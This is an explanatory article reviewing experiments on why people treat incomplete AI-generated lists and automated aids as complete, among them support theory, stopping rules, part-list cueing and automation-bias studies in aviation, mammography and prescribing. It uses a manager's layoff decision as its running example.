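| How the manager thinks about the problems | Support for "on the list" | Support for "not on the list" | Judged probability of "not on the list" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few words for each side | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |
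| Listed problems spelled out, the rest left as "anything else" | 70 | 10 | 0.125 |
| Both sides spelled out | 70 | 20 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the manager knows no more about what the list leaves out than in the first, yet the omissions seem much less likely to matter. The last row shows what might happen if somebody replaced "anything else" with "an earlier layoff, a customer contract, a pending complaint or anything else".

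The comparison assumes that the short and long descriptions cover the same problems. A real AI list will usually include some problems that the manager would never have thought of, so less is left off it. This justifies part of the drop in the manager's estimate of what is missing. Support theory explains why the drop might be too large.

The theory also applies beyond students and puzzles. Physicians who read short descriptions of patients tended to discount possibilities that the question did not specify.

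### When naming examples backfires

Trying to correct this by naming examples from the unlisted part can make the problem worse, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found. They asked 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States to judge how likely various things were. One question described Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the chance that she hates "some types of pets", some the chance that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others the chance that she hates "horses or some other types of pets".

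The three questions are logically equivalent, but the average estimate was 56.2 out of 100 when the question named no example, 57.3 when it named a likely one, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 when it named an unlikely one, such as horses. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, students thought that death from "a natural cause" was more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".

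Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people normally interpret a category in terms of its typical members, so naming a typical member changes little, while naming an atypical one makes the whole category seem less plausible. Other students spent a minute memorising a list of words that included the example, then answered the question that didn't mention it. Their average estimates were about 55 whether the example was likely or unlikely. Apparently the example changed the judgement only when it was part of what people were judging, which is a problem for any explanation of the illusion based on memory alone.

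The experiment used only eight questions, and the researchers dropped one because the students' ratings showed that its likely and unlikely examples were the wrong way round. The pattern was clearer across students than across questions, although the drop for unlikely examples was statistically significant in both analyses. The researchers also think that people may average the support of the examples when judging how well something fits a description, as with Sarah, but add it up when judging how often something happens. Estimating how many cars have a flat battery is a judgement of how often something happens, so the result doesn't overturn the fault-tree findings.

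It makes the popular advice to add a phrase like "or anything else, such as an earlier layoff" look less reliable. The phrase should help if the manager thinks an earlier layoff is a likely source of trouble. But a manager who considers the March layoff settled may find the example far-fetched and conclude that whatever else is missing is probably far-fetched too.

### Feeling informed with half the facts

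In the fault-tree experiments, people at least had to think about what the tree left out. Gehlbach and colleagues tested something closer to how people ordinarily decide, which is by reading something and then choosing. American adults recruited online read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, then recommended either merging it with another school or keeping the two separate.

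The full article gave three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read only the neutral point and the three arguments for one side. They had no way of knowing that another version existed.

People with four pieces of information rated it as adequate as people with seven did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.022. They also felt about equally competent to decide, with averages of 0.80 and 0.81 in the two partial groups and 0.81 in the full group. But the missing arguments strongly affected their recommendations. In the full group, 55% favoured merging, compared with about 88% of those who had read only the arguments for it and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against it.

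The people with less information were also more confident, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. Some of them then read a second article with the missing arguments, and their confidence fell from 71 to 67. This might not happen with an AI list, because each partial article argued for only one side, and a one-sided case is easy to feel sure about. An AI list of things to consider before a layoff would normally include points on both sides.

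The adequacy scale doesn't measure perceived completeness either. It combined five ratings, including how relevant, believable and trustworthy the information was, and an article can be all of those things and still leave out half the story. People in every group also said they still had questions, with average answers around the middle of the scale. So they felt they knew enough but didn't believe they knew everything, and someone can feel that way about a list without thinking it complete.

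Even the "full" article gave only seven facts about a decision that would involve hundreds. Both groups therefore lacked most of what a school board would need, but both rated their information as fairly adequate. The comparison is good evidence that people felt about equally informed with four facts or seven. It is weaker evidence about whether either group thought the article covered everything.

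Gehlbach and colleagues had expected people to cling to their first recommendation after reading the missing arguments. About two-thirds did keep it, but enough of the others switched that the two partial groups combined favoured merging about as often as the full group. The participants probably had no strong prior opinions about the fictional school, which would have made it easier for them to change their minds. Still, the main difficulty was that they hadn't been told what was missing, and many used the missing arguments once they had them.

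### Omission neglect

Consumer researchers use the term "omission neglect" for people's insensitivity to missing information. For example, a shopper might read about a camera's resolution, zoom and price and quickly form a firm opinion of it, without noticing that the description leaves out battery life, which the shopper cares about. The shopper treats the facts provided as all the facts that matter.

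The shopper makes no estimate of what is missing, whereas people in the fault-tree experiments estimated "all other problems" poorly. The manager may be more like the shopper. A manager who reads about severance, selection criteria and morale has plenty to think about, and nothing there prompts them to ask what the list left out.

Comparison can make an omission visible. If the next camera's description gives its battery life, the shopper is more likely to notice that the first one didn't. Comparing two AI lists could likewise help a manager notice items that appear on only one. But if both lists omit the same item, their agreement might even reassure the manager that nothing is missing.

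### Length, headings and tone

A partial list from an AI could look complete because AI answers are long and tidy, read smoothly, and rarely sound unsure. Most claims about these features are plausible guesses, but the experiments on fault trees provide some evidence on length and layout.

Besides removing branches from the tree, Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two without changing the causes it covered. People then judged those causes to be more important. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Along with the equal-shares explanation, this suggests that the number of separate entries matters more than the number of words. Five bullets on discrimination, severance, contracts, privacy and notice should make the listed legal risks seem more important than one bullet on "legal risk" would. A longer paragraph under that one bullet might make little difference. But the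 people in the study were judging why a car wouldn't start, and nobody asked them how complete the tree was.

Length may also mislead managers, because a long list from a person is usually a sign of care. A colleague who brings 20 considerations to a meeting has probably spent some time on the problem, but an AI system can write 20 in seconds about almost anything. Simon and Siebert's lists were nearly all the same length, yet some were far more complete than others. Length is still somewhat informative, since a list of 20 different factors covers more than the first five of them would.

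Headings could make a partial list look complete. A manager who sees "Legal", "Financial" and "People" above three groups of bullets may feel that any legal problem has a place on the list, and therefore that it has been covered. The layout looks the same whether a heading has every important item beneath it or only half of them. This effect seems likely, but confirming it would take an experiment with headings.

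The case that fluent writing makes a list look complete is more indirect. People tend to find a statement more believable when it is easy to read, but that concerns the items on the list, not the missing ones. Smooth writing might still make readers less inclined to question the list. A confident tone could also add credibility by suggesting that the writer knows the subject and would have mentioned anything important.

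Researchers could test these ideas fairly easily by showing managers the same 15 factors as a paragraph, as plain bullets or as bullets under headings, and asking what share of the important factors the list contained. Any difference between the answers would be an effect of format. They would also need to show some managers a list with five of the factors removed. If managers thought that list was just as complete, they would be making the same mistake people made with the fault tree.

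AI answers to legal and medical questions often end with a suggestion to consult a professional. This is good advice, and it indicates that the list may not be enough, but it packs everything the list leaves out into one general line. Under support theory, readers would give that line little weight beside 20 detailed bullets, and a manager who has just read them all may well put off consulting a lawyer.

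## Why does the search for further factors stop?

A manager who thinks a list is nearly complete has a reason to stop looking. But people also stop without considering how much the list covers, because they feel they have enough or because nothing new is turning up. A stopping rule, as researchers call it, is the test a person uses to decide when to stop, and people often apply one without being aware of it.

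### Four stopping rules

Much of the research concerns systems analysts, who interview the future users of software to find out what it has to do. An analyst who stops asking too soon will leave requirements out of the design. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, set out four stopping rules that an analyst might use. Each could also lead a manager to stop searching after receiving an AI-generated list.

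| Stopping rule | The person stops when | How an AI list can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental list | Everything on a list in the person's head has an answer | The AI's headings match what the manager had in mind |
| Magnitude threshold | The information gathered feels like enough | Twenty items arrive at once |
| Difference threshold | The latest piece of information adds too little | The later items overlap with earlier ones |
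| Representational stability | The person's picture of the problem no longer changes | The list provides an orderly picture straight away |

In the layoff case, a manager might start with severance, discrimination claims and morale in mind, find all three on the AI's list and feel finished. A manager with no list of their own can adopt the AI's, and then stops searching at the end of it, even if it leaves factors out.

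A lack of new items is also a poor guide to whether a list is complete. Simon and Siebert's AI lists were repetitive, yet most of them had serious gaps. Repetition suggests that the model has little more to add, but the company's files may still contain many more factors.

In *Who's Sense is This?*, Cheng and Houben (2026) note that people tend to understand a complicated situation vaguely at first and more clearly later. In groups, someone who sees another person's insight too early may fix on it without checking how good it is. They argue that AI could have the same effect, because it usually offers a clear interpretation while the user's own is still unformed. They have no data on this, but it would explain how someone could settle on a poor understanding of a problem.

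Which rule people use seems to depend on how familiar the task is. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, had 124 students search online for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield, then explain why they had stopped. The students used a mental list in 54% of cases for the television and 50% for the job. For the map, where few would have known what to look for, 57% stopped when they felt they had enough. The study repeated a 2007 experiment in which Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe found similar figures among 115 students.

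These percentages are rough because the three people who sorted the students' explanations into categories at first agreed only moderately often, and because students may not know why they stopped. Still, for an experienced HR director, a layoff probably resembles the television search, while for a manager who has never handled one, it probably resembles the map search. If so, the inexperienced manager relies on a feeling of "enough" to decide when to stop, and a long list can produce that feeling within seconds.

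The choice of stopping rule may also affect what people find. In Pitts and Browne (2004), *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, 54 practising analysts gathered requirements in a laboratory. Those who used certain rules gathered more requirements and a more complete set. But the analysts chose their own rules, so the more skilled ones may have preferred those rules.

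### Part-list cueing

A manager who does keep looking may struggle to think of further factors, because reading the list can make other items harder to recall. In a 1968 experiment on this effect, the psychologist Norman Slamecka had people study a list of words and then try to recall it. Those who received some of the words as a hint recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who received no hint.

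One of several causes psychologists have proposed is competition in memory. Reading an item strengthens it in memory, so when people search for something new, they keep recalling the items they have just read. After enough failed attempts, they give up.

Another explanation is that the list disrupts the person's own way of searching. A manager who thought back over the year month by month would come to the March layoff almost at once. After reading a list arranged by topic, the same manager may go through severance, morale and handover instead, and never think of the layoff. If this is right, people should remember much of what they missed once the list is put away. A third explanation is that the hints cause people to suppress the other items, which would make the loss last longer. Experiments have found both recovery and longer-lasting loss, depending partly on how people learned the material.

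It is unclear how much of this applies to managers. Participants in such experiments recall words they have recently memorised, whereas managers have to work out many of the relevant factors for the first time. An AI list can also help managers remember other factors. A bullet on notice law might remind one manager of March but distract another from it.

### Event plans with steps removed

In the experiment closest to the manager's situation, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 2025) asked 300 American adults to write plans for a staff retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. For two of these events, about half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a bulleted plan from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The researchers had secretly deleted three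 important steps from each AI plan.

People who saw the AI plan included 17.9% of the deleted steps in their own, compared with 24.7% for people who had no AI plan. So reading a partial list made people about a quarter less likely to come up with the missing steps. The researchers offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event, so people had a reason to try.

People with an AI list found a smaller share of the missing factors by other means (s in the formula for final coverage) than people without one. But the AI plans were still a net benefit, because people who saw them covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for the others.

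In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants could choose whether to see the AI plan, and the gap was wider. Those who asked for it included the one deleted step 15.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those who declined. People who declined tended to be more confident planners to begin with, so the randomised result is the better guide.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people didn't check the AI plan thoroughly. Part-list cueing could also produce this result. So could copying, since a quarter of the plans people wrote after seeing the AI's were more than 80% similar to it on a text-similarity measure. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also relied on GPT-4 to score the plans, and nobody asked the participants how complete they thought the AI plan was.

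### When stopping is reasonable

Looking further takes time, so at some point it stops being worthwhile. Suppose that a decision has N material factors and that missing one costs V on average. If p is the coverage that the manager believes the list to have, and another search costs k, the search is worth making when

(1 − p) × s × N × V > k

The next table uses the same invented 50-factor decision, with s set to 0.4. It adds two invented costs, $2,000 for each missed factor and $3,000 for an afternoon of searching.

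| Starting point | Extra factors the manager expects to find | Expected benefit | Worth the afternoon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's own list, believed to cover 50% | 10 | $20,000 | Yes |
| AI list, believed to cover 70% | 6 | $12,000 | Yes |
| AI list, believed to cover 95% | 1 | $2,000 | No |

A better list leaves less to gain from further search, even for a manager who judges its coverage perfectly. Suppose further search costs $3,000 and is worthwhile only if the list's coverage is below 92.5%. A manager who believes coverage is higher than that should stop, but if it is actually 70%, stopping saves $3,000 and loses an expected $12,000.

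Part-list cueing would make it more reasonable to stop searching, because it would make the missing factors harder to find. If reading the AI list cut s from 0.4 to 0.1, the search in the middle row would yield 1.5 factors worth $3,000, only just enough to pay for the afternoon.

A manager who thinks only about the average missing factor will stop searching too early when one omission costs far more than the rest. If the 55 workers in the layoff case earn $200 a day, the company may owe them up to $660,000 in back pay. An afternoon's search that costs $3,000 is worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 220 chance of preventing that loss.

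The effort of searching can't explain every decision to stop. Asking the AI a follow-up question takes almost no effort, yet the manager may not ask one. Looking where the AI can't takes more time and effort, for example going through personnel records or calling a colleague who was there at the time. The manager has to do that work now, while the company and the workers bear most of the loss if the list turns out to be missing something.

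People rarely do this calculation. By 1998, Pitts and Browne could cite considerable evidence that people don't follow economic stopping rules, as well as studies in which people stopped too soon. The calculation shows when it makes sense to stop, but it doesn't describe how managers decide to.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can leave a question open by admitting they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether they still do so when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer.

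The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so the results don't measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use. Several stronger models answered most of the questions correctly much of the time, but all of them failed on the hardest one.

The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, they earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

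| Experiment | Without AI | With AI | Without AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (replication) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (reminder of the stakes at every question) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer appeared automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. The AI must have led some people to miss questions they would have got right on their own. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

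Financial incentives made people more careful. They asked for the AI's answer less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment). Those with access to AI also got more questions right in all three experiments that used incentives. People declined somewhat more often in the third and fourth experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of incentives on declining, but found no sign of this.

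Even with money at stake, a large gap remained between people with and without AI. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake got 17% of the questions right and declined 2%, so they got about 81% wrong. At 10 cents gained per right answer and lost per wrong one, that works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions. They could have avoided any loss by declining all six.

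Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was usually wrong, people's behaviour can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That seems too strong, because the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and it can be sensible to trust a source that is usually right even when it is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually correct. According to IBM Think, the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

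The experiments are indirect evidence about managers. A film question has a single answer, and people who accepted the AI's wrong one made commission errors, whereas a list of considerations is open-ended. The equivalent of "I don't know" for a list would be something like "I don't know what else matters here." The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough. This effect may carry over to managers, which would make a magnitude threshold easier to reach.

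### Why an omission raises no alarm

AI advice can also make people less sure of themselves. In a 2026 experiment published in *Decision Support Systems*, Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School had 440 people play a money-sharing game. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much to give the other player, predicted how much the other player had given and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own.

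Salvador (2026) reports in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* that people became less confident after seeing a conflicting estimate, and that confidence fell further among those who rejected it and kept their own answer. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall might have come from answering twice. It used scripted numbers instead of a working chatbot and did not study managers making decisions at work.

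The two sets of results may differ because of whether people already had an answer when they saw the AI's. In the money game, everyone had committed to a number and then saw a different one. Many people in the film experiments probably had no firm answer, so the AI supplied one. This explanation is speculative, since the experiments differ in many other ways.

An omission is more like the film questions than like two conflicting numbers, because a list that leaves out the March layoff doesn't contradict anything the manager believes. The manager can notice the gap only if they have already thought of the layoff and expect to see it on the list. Otherwise, they won't feel the discomfort that might restart the search.

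The event-planning experiment fits this explanation. Each AI plan lacked three important steps, but people who saw the plans ended up more confident in the AI's information than people who hadn't.

Confidence is still useful when it tracks accuracy. Among participants in the money game whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. But managers can only be uncertain about questions they have thought of, and one who is rightly confident about severance and selection criteria may not have thought about notice.

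### Deadlines and accountability

Time pressure gives a manager another reason to stop at the AI's list. A 2026 paper in the *Academy of Management Review* proposes that managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure may gradually lose the practical judgement they would otherwise develop through experience. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* that such a manager may stop gathering information first-hand or asking colleagues for different views. Those are also the most likely ways to find out about something like the March layoff.

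The paper's model predicts the opposite when managers have to justify their decisions to colleagues, employees, customers or a regulator. They have more reason to question the AI's answer and compare it with direct evidence, which may strengthen their judgement. This is a theory, and the paper includes no measurements of managers. Other evidence suggests that time pressure isn't the only cause. Marcoccia and colleagues describe recent experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a mistaken AI became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

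There is some evidence from workplaces, though it concerns effort in general. In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. According to Nordqvist, workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show that AI caused workers to think less. People may trust AI most on routine tasks that need little thought.

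Accountability probably helps with omissions only if it extends beyond the items on the list. A manager who expects to defend each bullet will check each bullet, but in the layoff case every bullet is correct, so checking them doesn't reveal what is missing. Nordqvist suggests that the person responsible should also be able to explain which alternatives they rejected and who may be affected. A manager who had to explain who may be affected might well think of the 30 people who left in March.

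## Do people miss what an automated aid fails to mention?

The manager in the layoff case knows about the March layoff but overlooks it because nothing on the AI's list brings it to mind. Researchers in aviation and medicine have created similar situations by giving people an aid that points out most problems but not all of them, leaving evidence of the others in view, and counting what people miss. They can count the misses because they know what there was to find.

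An aid's net effect is the change in how much people find overall. Its omission effect is the change in how much they find of what the aid leaves out. An aid can have both a good net effect and a bad omission effect.

### Gauges in plain view

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a computer task that imitated parts of flying an airliner. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes or fail to announce an event, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

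The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the same error rates for the version that Skitka published in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

At six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. The table shows the average number of correct responses to each kind of event. (For unannounced events, any response counted as correct. The 6.0 follows from the other figures.)

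| Event | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid announced it correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid did not announce it | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

So the students did better overall with the aid, by five events in 100, and much worse on the events it left out.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the students estimated on average that the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. So on average they had no illusion of completeness, but they still missed 41% of the events it left out. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more (correlation 0.44). A manager could likewise know that AI lists have gaps and still leave it to the AI to come up with the items.

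Warnings didn't seem to help with omissions either. In a second experiment, 144 students did the task alone or in pairs, always with the aid. Some were told that they must verify its instructions, and others were also taught about omission and commission errors. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Training, working with a partner, and adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions made no detectable difference. Teaching people about the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. People can check an instruction when it appears on the screen, but to catch an unannounced event they have to watch the gauges all the time. The word "Verify" also appeared only when the aid announced something, so it couldn't remind anyone to check the gauges when the aid missed an event.

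### Cancers that the software didn't mark

Students in a laboratory may be less careful than professionals. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of British professionals who read mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. Twenty of them read 60 cases with software that marks suspicious areas. They were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks.

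Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the software failed to mark 20 of the cancers. The readers recalled so few of the women with unmarked cancers that the researchers ran a second study, in which 19 other readers saw the same cases without any marks.

| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
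|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without them, the figures for cancers where the software marked nothing were 33% and 54%, which is still a large gap.

The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the software also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it could mean that these readers were generally less likely to recall patients. If so, perhaps 16 of the 25 points in the bottom row come from the missing marks. Qualifications are unlikely to explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists,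 compared with six of the 19 without it.

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by reanalysing an earlier trial. In that trial, 50 readers each judged the same 180 cases twice, once with the software and once without, and the software made no significant difference on average. The reanalysis suggests this average hid two opposite effects. On 45 relatively easy cancers, most of which the software had marked, it raised the chance of a recall by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases. On 15 difficult cancers, it lowered the chance by 14.5 points for the six best readers. The analysis was exploratory and six readers is very few, but it makes sense that the software could most harm the performance of readers who would have found the most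 cancers without it.

A missing mark could lead someone to miss a cancer in at least two ways. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that marks draw people's attention to certain areas, so they search the rest less. Alberdi and colleagues think some readers may have seen the abnormality but decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. A manager could make either mistake. One never thinks of March, while another thinks of it but drops it because it wasn't on the AI's list. Searching for longer might help the first manager, but the second has already found the omitted factor.

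The readers in the 2004 study had all used the software before, on sets of cases where it missed about a third of the cancers. This time it missed two-thirds. Only ten readers filled in the questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful than last time. Apparently, an aid's coverage can fall by half without some experienced users noticing.

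### Doctors with a list of possible diagnoses

A differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, is much closer to a list of considerations than a mark on an X-ray is. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 doctors in Japan read 16 case histories and wrote down up to three possible diagnoses for each. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The researchers had picked the cases so that the correct diagnosis was missing from the AI's list for eight of the 16.

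When the correct diagnosis was on the list, 84.1% of the answers from doctors with the list included it, compared with 72.7% from doctors without one. When it was missing, the figures were 30.7% and 38.6%. The two effects nearly cancelled out, at 57.4% and 56.3% overall. This is the pattern that an omission effect would produce, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and a trial with 11 doctors in each group could easily miss a real effect or show one by chance. (Harada and colleagues use "omission error" in another sense, for a doctor's failure to include a correct diagnosis that was on the list.)

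A second analysis of the same trial gives stronger evidence that the list influenced what the doctors wrote. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, found that 70.2% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw the AI's list were on it, compared with 55.1% of those from doctors who never saw it. Some overlap was expected because the doctors and the AI worked from the same symptoms. The gap was about ten percentage points for the doctors' first choice and nearly 19 for their third. Doctors might otherwise have used the third line for a less obvious diagnosis, so the list may have displaced some of their own ideas. Even when the list omitted the correct diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw the list were on it.

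Most of the more experienced doctors said they had made their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most of the interns had gone to the list soon after reading the case. The list had a smaller influence on the most senior doctors, and it was not statistically significant. The order in which they worked could explain this, but they also knew more.

Evidence from real clinics is less clear. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* examined cases in which an AI system had taken the patient's history and listed ten possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the list in only half of the cases. Diagnostic errors were about twice as common when it was on the list as when it was missing, the opposite of what we would expect if doctors tended to miss diagnoses the list left out. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the study was observational,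 so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

### Trials with language models

The net effect of language models on diagnosis varies widely. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model got 77.5% of diagnoses right and those without got 32.4%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from 2026 that found average gains for clinicians on several measures, but also large differences between studies and a substantial risk of bias. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists from a model helped less experienced doctors but not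 specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the benefit.

These averages don't show whether doctors became worse at finding what the model left out. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, and one group saw GPT-4's list of the five most likely diagnoses. GPT-4 is now an old model. This group's accuracy was 2.5 points higher than that of radiologists without AI, but the difference wasn't significant.

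The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In those cases, radiologists gave it as their own answer 80% of the time when the explanation beside it was also wrong, and 63% of the time when the explanation was correct. Another group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, and followed it in only 25% to 31% of the cases where it was wrong. A list of alternatives may give the impression that the AI has already considered and rejected the other possibilities. But each of these figures is based on only a few cases, and the model didn't make the same mistakes in both formats. In three of the seven cases, the correct diagnosis appeared further down the list, so the list figures combine lists that included the correct diagnosis with lists that omitted it, which Harada and colleagues kept separate.

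Such figures are easy to overinterpret without knowing how people did unaided. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. In 120 readings where the AI's prediction was wrong, their final diagnosis matched it 93 times. They had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those 93 readings, so the high match rate doesn't by itself show blind trust. In only 12 did they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Across all 5,264 readings with AI, they corrected 477 errors and changed 32 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

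A system can reduce commission errors by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 63% alone, 53% with the AI's predictions and 62% when the system withheld some of them. But false negatives increased, meaning that clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. Withholding doubtful predictions may therefore replace some commission errors with omission errors.

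### How a helpful aid can hide a loss

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest figures for comparing the two effects. The researchers had 120 Australian medical students prescribe drugs for imaginary patients. Each case contained one serious prescribing error, such as a dangerous dose. The students missed it 49.1% of the time with no alerts, 8.3% when the software alerted them to it, and 77.8% when the software should have alerted them but didn't. They could look up any drug in a reference built into the system, and the researchers had told them to always do so.

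In the cases with a missing alert, the software also gave a false alarm about another drug. Some students may have dealt with the false alarm and felt they had finished checking, so the missing alert may not account for the whole rise. A manager reading an AI list is in a similar position, however, because the list includes plenty to deal with while leaving other things out.

Suppose that a hospital's software alerts doctors to a share c of all serious prescribing errors, that they catch a share f of those, and that they catch a share s of the rest. Then

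share of errors caught = c × f + (1 − c) × s

This is the earlier formula for final coverage, with f included because people sometimes override a correct alert. The students' results give f = 0.917 and s = 0.222, while people with no alerts caught 50.9% of all errors. If the software covers 90% of errors, the results for 1,000 errors are as follows.

| Errors | Number | Caught without software | Caught with software |
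|---|---|---|---|
| Software gives an alert | 900 | 458 | 825 |
| Software gives no alert | 100 | 51 | 22 |
| All | 1,000 | 509 | 847 |

The hospital should clearly use the software, because it prevents 338 mistakes overall, but it also makes doctors miss 29 errors they would otherwise have caught. A hospital that tracked only the total would see a large improvement and might never look at the second row. If the 100 errors in that row were the most dangerous ones, the total would be a poor measure of how many patients were harmed.

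With the same values of f and s, the software has a net benefit only if it covers at least about 41% of errors. This calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that the errors the software misses are no harder to find than the others. It also assumes that people trust poor software as much as good software. In practice, they would probably notice if a system missed more than half of the errors, though the mammogram readers are a reason to doubt this.

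### From cockpits and clinics to managers

People can overlook something even when the evidence is available to them, and this is the finding that carries over best to managers. The gauges were on the screen and the drug reference was a click away, much as the March layoff is in the manager's memory. A missing alert made the medical students less than half as likely to catch an error, a larger effect than in the event-planning experiment, where people became about a quarter less likely to include a missing step.

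How much an AI list can make managers miss depends on how much they would have noticed without it. The students in the flight task noticed 97% of the events without the aid, so their detection rate had room to fall a long way. If only one manager in ten would have connected the March layoff with notice law unaided, an AI list that omits the connection could lower that share by ten percentage points at most. The omission effect may therefore be small for obscure factors, which few people think of anyway. The risk is greater for factors managers would normally remember.

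The tasks also allowed very little time. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds, and the doctors in Japan had two minutes per case. A manager can think about a layoff decision overnight or discuss it with a colleague, and so has more chances to notice an omitted factor. But the manager has no gauge to check, and may start from the same list the next morning.

A missing alert is also stronger evidence than a missing item on a list. Alerting software checks for a defined set of problems, so when it works well, the absence of an alert is good evidence that nothing is wrong. Alberdi and colleagues point out that relying on it can be rational. An AI system that lists things to consider hasn't checked the company for every possible problem, so a manager who takes a missing item to mean there is no problem is relying on a check the system didn't make.

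In each of these experiments, the researchers could count omissions because every case had a right answer. Omissions from a manager's list would be much harder to count because there is no agreed standard for when the list is complete. Unless a lawsuit reveals what was left out, a manager may never learn of it, whereas doctors often learn the true diagnosis eventually.

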